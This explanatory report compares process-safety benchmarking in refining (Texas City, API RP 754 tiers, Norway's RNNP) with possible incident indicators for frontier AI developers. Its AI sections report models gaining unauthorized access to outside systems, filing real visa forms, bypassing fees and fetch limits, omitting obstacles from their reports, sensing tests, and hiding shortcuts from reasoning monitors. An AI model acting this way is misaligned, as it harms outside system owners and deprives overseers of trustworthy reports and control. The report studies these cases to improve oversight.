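# Collecting and comparing safety indicators across AI developers

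## What safety benchmarking is and why the oil and chemical industries began it

Safety benchmarking means comparing a company's safety record with those of its peers or with its industry's average. It uses safety indicators, which are defined counts or measurements, repeated over time, that should show how well a company controls a hazard. Many oil, gas and chemical companies send these figures every year to a trade association or public body, which turns them into rates and trends. Nobody appears to run a comparable programme for frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether one could work for them depends on how the older programmes operate and how they came to choose their indicators, a choice that in American refining stems largely from one accident.

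### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower while a closed valve kept any of it from leaving. The tower's gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm never went off. The tower overfilled, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and evaporated. The engine of an idling pickup truck most likely ignited the vapor. The explosions and fires killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers nearby and injured another 180 people.

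The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), found, among other things, that BP's managers took the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe. In July 2004 the site reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP chief executive. From 2002 to 2004, however, the number of times material escaped from the refinery's pipes and vessels rose from 399 a year to 607. BP tracked that number but did not use it to manage the refinery. One BP vice-president told investigators that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but held off because injury rates had improved.

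Personal safety means protecting individual workers from things like falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, while process safety means preventing fires, explosions and accidental chemical releases. A refinery can do well on personal safety and badly on process safety, because handrails and seat belts don't stop a pipe from corroding. The injury rate was a poor guide even to deaths. It was the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other recordable injury.

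The refinery's bonus plan also used the injury rate. Cost targets made up half of the plan's weighting and safety a tenth, and for 2003–2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure. The refinery also tracked the share of process safety repairs and other follow-up actions that it closed on time. That share fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the manager responsible said the fall had begun when BP dropped the measure from its bonus formula.

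A consultancy, Solomon Associates, compared the Texas City refinery with similar refineries on operating cost, staffing, energy use and equipment availability (the share of time its equipment was fit to run), but on nothing specific to process safety. When Solomon's figures showed Texas City spending more on maintenance than its peers, the site set a goal of closing the 25 percent gap, even though the same figures ranked it 79th of 82 US refineries for equipment availability. This is probably the most useful detail in the case for anyone designing a benchmarking programme, because it shows that benchmarking strongly influenced managers and directed their efforts towards whatever was compared.

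The CSB concluded that refining and petrochemical companies in general, not just BP, were judging their risk of a major accident by injury trends. The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, concedes that the industry had no standardized measure of process safety at the time (API 2024). The practice continued after the accident. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the CSB found BP and its drilling contractor Transocean had focused on worker injury rates before the Macondo well disaster in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

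### From a recommendation to four tiers

In March 2007 the CSB asked API and the United Steelworkers (USW), the main union in US refineries, to write a national standard together for process safety indicators, both lagging and leading. A lagging indicator counts harm or releases that have already happened, such as the number of fires in a year. A leading indicator measures the state of the safeguards beforehand, such as the share of equipment inspections that are overdue. The distinction is blurry, and a near miss can count as either. In testimony to the CSB, API (2012) cited the safety scholar Andrew Hopkins's view that the label matters little as long as the indicator measures whether the controls work.

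The American Petroleum Institute (API) began work in May 2008 on Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754) and published it on April 22, 2010. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an arm of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, had set out definitions in 2007, which it describes as a key input. RP 754 sorts indicators into four tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
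| 1 | Releases of material with the more serious consequences | A leak catches fire and kills a worker |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A leak burns a worker, who needs treatment but misses no shifts |
| 3 | Challenges to the safeguards that stopped short of Tier 1 or 2 | Operators fill a tower past its safe limit and notice before anything escapes |
| 4 | Performance of the management system | The share of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule |

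The standard classes incidents in Tiers 1 and 2 as process safety events, and these are the scheme's lagging indicators. The exact criteria are based on injuries, damage costs and quantities released.

The tiers are based on the Swiss cheese model of accidents, which the psychologist James Reason proposed in 1990. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, applies this model to corrosion. A company designs and carries out its equipment audits badly and is slow to fix the problems they find, then corrosion becomes visible, and finally the pipe leaks. The leak belongs to Tier 1 or 2, and the earlier steps belong to Tiers 3 and 4. If small events come before big ones, as described in AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, a rise in small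 events may be a warning.

In hindsight, Texas City fits well with the idea that Tier 3 and 4 figures predict Tier 1 accidents. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the same tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. This would now count as Tier 3 under RP 754, but nobody reported it. One case does not establish that the figures predict accidents in general, and Gomez, who directed the CSB's work on recommendations, listed a test of this among the improvements the CSB still wanted.

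A second difficulty, which matters more for comparison, is that RP 754 gives standard definitions only for Tiers 1 and 2. Companies must keep Tier 3 and 4 indicators but choose their own, because, API reasonably argued, a simple blending plant and a reactor at extreme pressure need different safeguards. As a result, outsiders can compare companies only on past releases, because each company chooses its own versions of the indicators that might give warning and keeps the figures internal.

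### The dispute over who wrote the standard

The CSB had asked for a drafting committee that included labour, government, environmental and public-interest groups, and scientists. On August 4, 2009, in the final stages of drafting, the USW walked out. *USW withdraws from refinery safety talks with API* (Dittrick, 2009) reported that the union's vice-president, Gary Beevers, complained that 22 oil companies had one vote each while the workers' unions had only three votes, and that API had shut out environmental and public-interest organizations. API replied that it had followed the procedures of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and accused the union of tying its demands to national contract bargaining.

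API's own list of committee members is shorter than the union's. *ANSI / API RP-754* (Keim, 2012), written by the committee's vice-chair, lists 11 refiners, two chemical companies, five associations, three labour seats, and one seat each for a university centre, an engineering firm and government, whose seat the CSB itself held. The union's complaint still holds on this count, because operating companies had 13 of the 24 seats, a majority even without the trade associations. The appeal to ANSI also settles little. As Gomez explained, ANSI checks that a committee has followed certain procedures and does not judge the technical content of what it writes.

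The seats mattered because the two sides disagreed about what companies should report and what should count as an event. The union wanted companies to report all safety failures publicly. *Leading and Lagging Indicator Metrics* (Nibarger, 2012), the union's presentation to the CSB, reports that an early draft had warned that transparency at national level could be "counterproductive" because it would name and shame. The two sides also disagreed about flares, the burners that destroy gas a plant cannot contain. The majority did not count gas sent safely to a flare as an event, since the system had worked as designed. The union saw the flare as the last line of defence, used only after several other things have failed. Either definition is defensible, but the industry had the votes to adopt its own. Nibarger's example was again from Texas City, where BP's refinery flared more than 500,000 pounds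 of hydrocarbons over 40 days in April and May 2010. Under RP 754, the episode counted as neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2.

In 2012 the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* credited RP 754 with valuable contributions but listed nine major shortcomings, among them a committee "far too heavily weighted towards industry representatives" and without expertise in statistics. The board voted two to one to rate API's response acceptable but keep the recommendation open. It closed API's half of the recommendation in October 2022, after API had issued a third edition. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) acknowledges that the committee still had no regulators, environmental groups or civic leaders, and that API had therefore not met the condition about diverse sectors, but the board accepted the standard as an "acceptable alternative action". Five months later the board closed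 the union's half as well, and the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) notes that the USW had joined 10 of 11 meetings and calls.

It is unclear whether the board was right to settle. Companies adopted the standard quickly, and by API's count, firms with 91 percent of US refining capacity reported their 2011 figures to it. A standard that counted flaring and published every failure by name might have attracted fewer companies, which would have been a real loss because reporting was voluntary, or it might have attracted nearly as many. Nobody tried such a standard, so the quick adoption of this one is weak evidence that the industry needed to control the drafting.

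### The steps of a benchmarking programme

RP 754 supplies definitions, and definitions are only the start. A benchmarking programme in any industry has to get through six steps.

1. Define. Companies and the collector, meaning the body that receives the figures, agree on what counts as an event.
2. Count. Each company records its own events under that definition.
3. Divide by activity. Large plants have more leaks than small ones, so the collector divides each count by a denominator, a measure of how much work went on. RP 754 multiplies the number of events by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 people work in a year, and divides by all hours worked, contractors included. Gomez cited an estimate that a refinery with a workforce of 2,000 would have one or two Tier 1 events a year; at 4 million hours, that is a rate of 0.05 to 0.1.
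4. Check. The collector looks for missing and misclassified events. API set aside 2010 for implementation and 2011 for validating data before it planned to publish anything.
5. Pool. The collector combines the companies' figures into an industry rate and a trend.
6. Return results. Each company learns where it stands, and the public may learn something too.

A failure at an early step makes every later step unreliable. The vent stack in the 2005 Texas City explosion had been involved in eight earlier incidents. BP's databases omitted three of them and listed the other five as environmental releases, so no formula applied at step 3 could have recovered them.

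Five programmes, some older than RP 754, supply most of the evidence on how these steps work in practice. API surveys US refining and petrochemical companies every spring about their Tier 1 and 2 events, and sends each respondent an industry report and a comparison of its own figures with the industry's. The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP) has collected safety data from member companies worldwide since 1985, but cautions in *Safety performance indicators* (2026) that its process safety figures do not necessarily represent the whole industry because reporting is voluntary. According to Vinnem's *Risk Level Project in Norwegian Oil and Gas* (2025), Norway's RNNP, a project on risk levels in the country's petroleum industry, has reported every year since 2001 on injuries, the state of safety barriers and precursor events (events such as gas leaks that could become major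 accidents). Britain's safety regulator, HSE, has records of oil and gas escapes from offshore installations going back to 1992, which are listed in its *Offshore statistics*. SafeOCS, a US offshore programme sponsored by the Interior Department's safety bureau and run by a federal statistical agency, collects reports of equipment failures, which companies must submit by law, and of near misses, which they submit voluntarily. A statute keeps the submissions confidential.

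### The same question for AI developers

Frontier AI developers disclose safety failures, each in its own format. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a disclosure Anthropic made in October 2026. During testing, one of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Readers cannot tell from this whether Anthropic is safer or less safe than its competitors. The episode could be counted as one event or twenty, and no one can calculate a rate without the number of comparable test runs. Nobody outside the other developers can tell whether they had similar episodes and recorded them differently, or failed to notice them.

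Governments also differ on which incidents must be reported. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities after its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Two plans may lead to more reporting. A White House task force has put an official in charge of designing a process for AI companies to flag incidents, and Singapore's prime minister has proposed an international pilot, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Both plans would help with counting incidents, but neither would by itself give developers a common denominator for calculating incident rates.

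The developers may write the definitions themselves. In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body for AI safety without government oversight. That would involve less outside participation than even API's committee had. Whoever drafts the definitions will have to decide what counts as an event, the question that divided the refiners and the steelworkers. AI systems have no pipes or vessels, so an event can't be defined as a leak from one.

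## Defining events that every company counts in the same way

Refiners have an easier counting task than AI developers because a leak has a place, a time and a weight, but their counting rules are still long. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), which contains the instructions for API's annual survey, is 39 pages long. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) covers the same events in 91 pages, about thirty of which are worked examples. Most of the examples are borderline cases that two honest companies could easily count differently.

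### How RP 754 classifies a release

The company first checks whether something escaped from equipment designed to hold it, such as a pipe or tank, and whether the escape was unplanned or uncontrolled. The material need not be toxic or flammable, and steam counts if it burns someone. In one of CCPS's examples, an operator deliberately drains 20 barrels of a hard-to-ignite liquid into a system built for the purpose, which does not count as an event. In another, an operator drains water from a crude oil tank, forgets to close the valve and loses 20 barrels of crude within an hour, which counts as a Tier 1 event.

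The company then looks at the consequences. Any one of these is enough, and a release that meets criteria for both tiers goes in Tier 1.

1. Harm to people. The release belongs in Tier 1 if a worker dies or is unfit for work on any later day, or if a member of the public dies or enters hospital as an inpatient. It belongs in Tier 2 if a worker has a lesser injury that still needs more than first aid.
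2. Evacuation. An official orders people in the surrounding community to leave or to shelter indoors, even as a precaution. This is always Tier 1.
3. Fire or explosion damage. Tier 1 starts at $100,000 of direct cost and Tier 2 at $2,500. Direct cost includes repairs and cleanup but not fines, lost production or the cost of assessing the damage.
4. Quantity. If the material did not ignite, the company takes the largest amount that escaped in any one hour and compares it with a threshold for that kind of material. Outdoors, Tier 1 starts at 5 kg for the substances most poisonous to breathe and at 2,000 kg for some of the less flammable liquids. For flammable gas, it starts at 500 kg, and Tier 2 starts at 50 kg.

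A release through a relief valve or similar safety device counts only if it exceeds the quantity threshold and also has one of four listed consequences, such as liquid raining down or gas reaching a place where it could hurt someone.

In a hypothetical leak, a gasket fails on an outdoor propane pipe, and 600 kg of gas escapes at a steady rate over two hours before operators close a valve. The leak hurts nobody, officials order no evacuation and the gas does not ignite, so the leak's tier depends only on how much gas escaped in any one hour. That amount is 300 kg, which is above the 50 kg threshold for Tier 2 but below the 500 kg threshold for Tier 1, so this is a Tier 2 event. If all 600 kg had escaped within one hour, it would be a Tier 1 event.

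| Change to the example | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 kg escapes within one hour | Tier 1 | More than 500 kg in an hour |
| The 600 kg escapes evenly over 24 hours | Neither tier | Only 25 kg in any hour |
| The pipe is indoors | Tier 1 | The indoor threshold is 50 kg |
| The gas ignites and does $2,000 of damage | Neither tier | Only the damage counts once gas ignites |
| A contractor breathes the gas and is unfit for work the next day | Tier 1 | A lost workday |

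CCPS argues that once a release has ignited, the cost of the fire represents its "full potential for harm", so even a large release can fall below Tier 1. In one of its examples, a cracked furnace tube releases 13,000 pounds of flammable gas, nearly twelve times the Tier 1 threshold, and the gas burns inside the furnace. This is a Tier 2 event if the damage is $75,000, and neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2 if the damage is $2,000.

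That makes sense for gas that burns inside a furnace, but less so in the open, where the cost of a fire depends heavily on what is nearby. In another CCPS example, a pipe breaks, and the burning jet destroys a $350,000 crane parked next to it without doing significant damage to the plant. This is a Tier 1 event, but if the crane had been elsewhere, the same broken pipe might not have counted at all.

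### How the industry keeps its answers consistent

API and CCPS both turn the test into a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, but its wording can still leave room for disagreement. CCPS's guide includes two explosions that someone with only the definition could classify the opposite way from CCPS. Each does more than $100,000 of damage. In the first, hydrogen flows backwards through a shared vent pipe and explodes inside another part of the plant. CCPS puts this in neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2, because the hydrogen moved from one closed piece of equipment to another and never got out. In the second, a heater's burner goes out, an operator adds air by mistake, and fuel gas explodes inside the firebox. CCPS calls this Tier 1 even though nothing leaves the firebox, because fuel gas that flows without burning is already an uncontrolled release.

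The guide's worked examples show how to classify such cases, including which costs to count. In one example, a company spends $160,000 after a corrosion leak and fire. CCPS counts only $95,000 of this as direct cost, leaving out $15,000 for engineering and inspection and the extra $50,000 the company paid for a better grade of pipe. The fire is therefore a Tier 2 event.

Many of the rulings began as questions from companies. API learned from the partial data for 2010 where the standard was unclear. By July 2012, it had posted at least 25 new clarifications on its website and was holding quarterly webinars that averaged more than 50 attendees. According to *Explosion Protection*, from the trade magazine Chemical Processing, the drafting committee added examples to the second edition, published in 2016, to answer questions from those webinars.

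A list of twelve exclusions prevents other disputes about which events to count. The exclusions include office fires, falls unrelated to a release, events involving trucks not connected to the plant, routine emissions from regulated sources, and events at research laboratories. Companies must count events at pilot plants, which are trial versions of a production process.

Tier 1 still includes both leaks that hurt nobody and disasters like Texas City. Severity weights are meant to distinguish between them. A company gives each Tier 1 event 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in every category of consequence that applies: harm to people, fire damage, quantity released, disruption to the community and environmental damage. The total ranges from 1 to 135. The propane leak would score 1 point if all 600 kg escaped within an hour, while an accident that killed several workers would score at least 27. API made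 this scoring mandatory in the third edition, as the CSB noted when it closed its recommendation.

The American Petroleum Institute's scoring scheme gives 9 points to a worker's death and 9 points to a $10 million fire, then adds them together. This makes it hard to accept the institute's claims that a higher score does not make an event "worse" and that the points do not equate one kind of consequence with another.

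Two companies that follow these rules could still report the same spill differently, because each may classify a spilled chemical by either its safety data sheet or a laboratory test, as long as it always uses the same method. CCPS gives the example of a 20-barrel spill of weak bleach. The data sheet describes a strong base, which makes the spill a Tier 2 event, but a test that day shows a much milder liquid, so the spill doesn't count as an event.

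The definitions also change over time, which can distort trends. The 2016 edition raised the Tier 1 threshold for fire damage from $25,000 to $100,000, which moved some fires into Tier 2 without changing the combined total. The 2021 edition moved outdoor spills of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and stopped counting spills of moderate acids and bases by quantity. CCPS acknowledges that reported events may fall as a result even if companies spill just as much.

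### What the definitions leave out

The CSB objected in 2012 that RP 754 missed a "likely sizable number" of events that could predict serious failures. The CSB's examples included releases that stayed under the thresholds because control systems worked, and routine emissions allowed by permits.

CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), an earlier edition of the guide, gives two examples of what the CSB had in mind. In one, ten barrels of gasoline leak steadily from a pipe into the soil over two weeks. The rate is about 0.03 barrels an hour, so the leak is neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2, whereas ten barrels within an hour would be Tier 1. In the other, something goes wrong in a processing unit, a relief valve opens as designed, and gas escapes harmlessly through a vent. This doesn't count either, for much the same reason that flaring doesn't.

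These exclusions are sensible for judging the danger of an explosion, since a slow leak is much less likely to build up a large cloud of vapor. But the CSB was asking how well a company looks after its pipes, and its objection is strong. The slow leak may be the more worrying of the two in that respect, because gasoline ran out for two weeks before anyone stopped it.

However, a committee can't sensibly set thresholds for more kinds of events without an agreed scale of how bad they are. Before the second edition, the committee considered basing its thresholds on an international classification of chemical hazards, which would have brought in long-term dangers such as cancer. Chemical Processing reports that the committee rejected this because the classification did not rank those dangers by strength. It would have treated ethanol the same as 1-azoxypropane, a chemical that some studies found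 to be about 100 million times more potent. AI developers lack an agreed scale for most of what they would want to count.

### Why outsiders can't compare Tiers 3 and 4

Companies can record many of the excluded events in Tier 3, but CCPS's examples repeatedly describe this as something a company "may choose" to do. The guide describes both Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators as "too facility-specific for benchmarking". API told the CSB that an indicator is useful for comparing organizations only if everyone can apply its definition consistently and objectively.

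Many sites track a typical Tier 3 indicator, how often a process exceeds its safe operating limits, such as a maximum pressure or temperature. Each site sets those limits for its own equipment, so counts from different sites are hard to compare. If two identical plants had identical upsets, the one with the more cautious limits would record exceeding them more often and look worse.

Reporting habits also distort the numbers. CCPS observes that near-miss reports tend to rise when a company starts a reporting programme, and treats the early rise as a good sign because people are noticing and reporting problems. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a high count reflects poor control of the plant or good reporting by its staff.

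The CSB still thought the lack of standard definitions would seriously limit how useful Tiers 3 and 4 could be to the industry. Both sides have a point, but API may have given up too early. CCPS already suggests some counting rules that any plant could follow. For instance, if inspectors find that the wall of one stretch of pipe has become too thin in several places, the company records one event. An industry could agree on many such rules and still let each site set its own limits. The counts would remain imperfect, but outsiders would at least know what each one included.

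### What AI developers published in 2026

Frontier AI developers now publish a good deal about how their models misbehave. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and the fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of "similar or worse severity".

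In October the company followed this with Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that included the visa forms. It sorted the behavior into four categories:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a token or a fee to reach data;
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

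Anthropic considered all of this much less severe than the incidents it had described in September, and it may well be right. It withheld some details to protect the organizations involved. But running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw also sounds like unauthorized access. Anthropic separated the two groups by judging their severity, and another developer couldn't apply that judgement the way a refiner applies a 500 kg threshold.

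OpenAI instead measured improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the company's two new models took fewer such actions than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card, a technical report that OpenAI publishes with a model, also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

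Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

These results are not a sound basis for comparing the companies' safety. Anthropic's cases happened on real systems, during tests and internal use, while OpenAI's figures come from simulated tasks that it chose, and Google's come from a single training run. "Unauthorized access", "improper action" and "shortcut" also have different thresholds, so one company might count a link-shortening trick as a shortcut while another might not count it at all. The companies published these results for other purposes.

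Google's result shows that a common definition has to be based on what the model did. A programme that counted only the shortcuts a model admitted to in its reasoning would have recorded a large improvement in that training run.

### Proposals for common AI measures

Several existing proposals sound like a common set of indicators but standardize something else. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, published an issue brief called *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Its tiers apply to reporting on safety tests in biology, not to things that went wrong, so they resemble those in RP 754 mostly in name.

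Some proposed risk frameworks for frontier AI use key risk indicators, such as a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, with a threshold at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. These indicators could be comparable if every developer ran the same test in the same way. But they would measure the size of the hazard, which is more like recording how much propane a site stores than how often it leaks.

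The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, is closer to what a counting programme needs. It standardizes the information in an incident report. API's survey does this with a form on which companies enter the time of each event, the type of process, the point of release and up to three causes. But API's form works only because companies have already used the tests for Tiers 1 and 2 to decide which events to enter. Legal definitions of an AI incident partly determine which events to report, but they differ between jurisdictions.

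### Three possible indicators

The third edition of the standard, the American Petroleum Institute's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2021), is based on four principles. An indicator should drive improvement and learning. It should be fairly easy to implement, and fairly easy for workers and the public to understand. It should be statistically valid for the industry, the company or the site, which requires a consistent definition, enough data, a denominator and a fairly stable group of reporting companies. Finally, it should be suitable for benchmarking at one of those levels. The three AI indicators below are invented examples that show how such measures would fare against these principles.

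#### Planned safety evaluations completed before release

One possible indicator is the share of planned safety tests that a developer finishes before releasing a model. It is similar to a Tier 4 indicator such as the share of equipment inspected on schedule. It is easy to understand and, as a percentage, needs no separate denominator. It could be valuable inside a company because a falling share would show that the company was cutting safety work to meet release dates, much as the falling share of completed follow-up actions at Texas City showed that safety work was being left undone.

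The share of planned tests that a developer finishes before release can't be fairly compared across companies because each developer writes its own plan. A company that planned ten easy tests and finished them all would score 100 percent, while one that planned 200 demanding tests and finished 190 would score 95 percent. Developers would first need a shared list of required tests, and even then the share would show only that the tests took place, not whether a model had recognized them as tests. They would also need a shared definition of "release", because internal use can begin well before the public gets a model, and some of the actions that Anthropic described in October took place during internal use.

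#### Activations of a containment safeguard

A containment safeguard keeps a model from reaching things it should not, for example by blocking an internet connection. Counting how often these safeguards activate would be much like counting demands on a safety system, which belongs in Tier 3, and engineers could learn a lot from the count.

As a way to compare companies, though, the count would have the same weakness as the refiners' operating limits. A developer with strict controls would record more activations than one with loose controls, even if their models behaved identically. Dividing failures by activations doesn't fix this, because a filter that blocked thousands of harmless requests would make the share of failures look tiny.

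The indicator could also miss the worst cases. In the four incidents that Anthropic described in September, the models had internet access by mistake, so there may have been no barrier for them to activate. A count of zero could mean either that the models never tried to get out or that nothing would have stopped them.

#### Unauthorized model actions on outside systems

This is the most promising of the three because it concerns events that affect somebody else's property. An event could be any unplanned action that a model takes on a computer system outside the developer's control without the owner's permission. Tier 1 might cover cases where the model took private data, changed something or disrupted a service. Tier 2 might cover cases where it got past an access restriction without doing any of those things.

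Anthropic's October categories are a useful test of this draft. Bypassing a fee to access data would be at least Tier 2. Running commands on a server could be in either tier, depending on what the commands did. Submitting a false form is harder to place, because anyone can submit a form on a public website, but an official may then have to deal with the false one. The link-shortening trick probably belongs in neither tier, because the limit Claude evaded was Anthropic's own. A drafting committee would have to settle each of these cases in writing, as CCPS did for the hydrogen and the heater.

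It would also need a rule for repeated events such as the 20 visa applications. CCPS's rule for thin spots in a pipe suggests counting one event per underlying fault, which would probably make the applications a single event. Counting one event per test run could make them separate events. Either rule would work if every developer used the same one.

It can also be unclear who should count an incident when more than one organization is involved. RP 754 assigns responsibility for a facility in advance, and at a shared site the company operating the unit where the incident began must count it. An outside partner built the tests in which all four of the September incidents occurred. Anthropic also left for a separate assessment an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. If the organization running the test had to count the event, as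 the shared-site rule implies, the institute would count that incident and it would be missing from the developers' figures. It would be better to assign every event to the company that trained the model and to require outside testers to notify that company.

RP 754 excludes research laboratories. If AI developers copied that exclusion, a developer might report almost nothing, since the cases in both of Anthropic's reports came from testing or internal use. The standard's rule for pilot plants is a better precedent. It counts a pilot plant because the plant makes the equivalent of a product the company could sell, and an unreleased frontier model under test is usually close to that.

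This indicator does well on two of the four principles, learning and ease of understanding, and a committee could probably make its definition consistent. Its main weakness is that it would produce too little data. Four serious incidents at one developer are too few to show a trend, and few companies would be reporting. RP 754 has a milder form of the same problem, since the CSB thought Tier 1 and 2 events would be too rare to give useful indicators for single sites and for many companies. A broad Tier 2 would help, because lesser events should be more common, but it would also bring in more borderline cases that need written rulings.

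## Turning counts into rates that can be compared

Dividing each count by a denominator corrects for differences in size, but the choice of denominator can change which company looks safer. Even with a well-chosen denominator, a rate based on only a handful of events is unreliable. Norway's petroleum regulator has worked on both problems for more than 25 years, and its methods are the best available guide to what AI developers could do.

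### Events per hour worked

The formula in RP 754, as Keim presented it to the CSB, is:

rate = number of events × 200,000 ÷ total hours worked

A company with 3 Tier 1 events in 4 million hours worked has a Tier 1 rate of 3 × 200,000 ÷ 4,000,000, or 0.15. That is 0.15 events a year for every 100 full-time workers, or about one event a year for every 670 workers. The same calculation would give a Tier 2 rate of 0.45 for 9 Tier 2 events.

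Hours worked are easier to compare between plants than throughput, the amount of material a plant processes, even though a pipe can leak when nobody is near it. A barrel of crude oil and a tonne of plastic are not equivalent amounts of activity, so an industry that handles both would have to convert one into the other. Throughput also drops to almost nothing while a unit is starting up, which can be when it is most dangerous, as at Texas City. Companies already record hours for their injury rates, and API's annual survey collects them along with each site's capacity.

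A taskforce of ICCA, the international council of chemical industry associations, also recommended events per hour worked, after more than two years of research and debate. Wang, Mentzer and colleagues (2013) confirmed in *Normalization of process safety lagging metrics* that hours were widely used, but they looked for denominators more closely tied to the process itself.

Hours worked are a flawed denominator because they depend on the number of people working rather than the amount of equipment. Suppose the company with the rate of 0.15 brings in contractors for a major overhaul and they work an extra million hours. If the number of events stays at 3, the rate falls to 0.12, although the plant is no safer. Automation has the opposite effect. A highly automated plant with the same pipes and the same 3 events, but half the usual staff, would have a rate of 0.30.

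### How Norway settled an argument about safety

In the late 1990s, union representatives in Norway's offshore oil industry claimed that safety was as bad as in the 1970s, and the authorities feared that risk was rising. Company managers replied that "safety had never been better". Vinnem describes considerable mistrust between the unions and the companies, and a need for figures both could accept.

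The regulator, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority or Havtil, began RNNP in 1999 to supply data. Its pilot report, published in spring 2001, covered 1996 to 2000, and according to Vinnem the parties quickly accepted the numbers as fact. The unions had been right that safety was getting worse, as Havtil (2026) notes that incidents with the potential to become major accidents increased over those years. But because the data began in 1996, they could not show whether safety was as bad as in the 1970s.

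The figures probably gained acceptance partly because the companies did not control them. Vinnem calls the Safety Forum, a body of unions, employers and authorities, the "owner" of RNNP because it approves each annual report and every change of method. Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), the project's main report, lists the Forum's members as three employers' associations and nine workers' organizations, with Havtil in the chair. Operating companies, by contrast, held most of the seats on the committee that wrote RP 754. The Forum may not have shaped RNNP's original method, however. Vinnem says it managed the project from the start, but Havtil dates the Forum's creation to 2001.

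Vinnem developed much of the method and still sits on RNNP's expert group, so he is not a neutral witness. His account of the early agreement is still credible because he is frank about what followed. He thinks trust between the parties has gradually deteriorated and safety has barely improved in the past decade.

### One number for the risk of a major accident

RNNP measures the risk of major accidents by counting precursor events, because there were almost no major accidents to count. The precursors include oil and gas leaks faster than 0.1 kg a second, partial losses of control over a well, ships on a collision course, and serious damage to a platform's structure.

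These events are not equally dangerous, so Havtil gives each a weight, the number of deaths that experts would expect on average from an event of that kind. Most events of a given kind lead to no deaths and a few might lead to many, so the weights are usually small fractions. Havtil's *Metoderapport Utviklingstrekk 2025 norsk sokkel*, the guide to the method, expresses the calculation as a sum over every kind of event *i* and every type of installation *j*:

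R = Σ (number of events *ij* × expected deaths per event *ij*)

Havtil then divides R by the hours worked. Multiplying the result by 100 million gives expected deaths per 100 million hours, the unit the offshore industry usually uses for its fatal accident rate.

The following example uses invented weights for an industry that works 40 million hours in a year.

| Precursor event | Number | Expected deaths per event | Expected deaths |
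|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas leak | 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Minor well incident | 6 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Serious structural damage | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 17 | | 0.10 |

The combined indicator is 0.10 ÷ 40 million × 100 million, or 0.25 expected deaths per 100 million hours. The single case of structural damage contributes half of it. If the next year is identical except for one additional near-blowout, weighted 0.5, the count rises only from 17 to 18, but the indicator rises sixfold, to 1.5.

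Havtil's real weights vary even more. For well incidents on a fixed platform, they range from 0.0015 for the mildest class to 0.56 for a serious release of shallow gas, which is more than 370 times as high. The weights also depend on which safeguards remain. A ship on a collision course with a fixed platform has a weight of 0.0081 if nobody is monitoring traffic around the platform and 0.0012 if somebody is.

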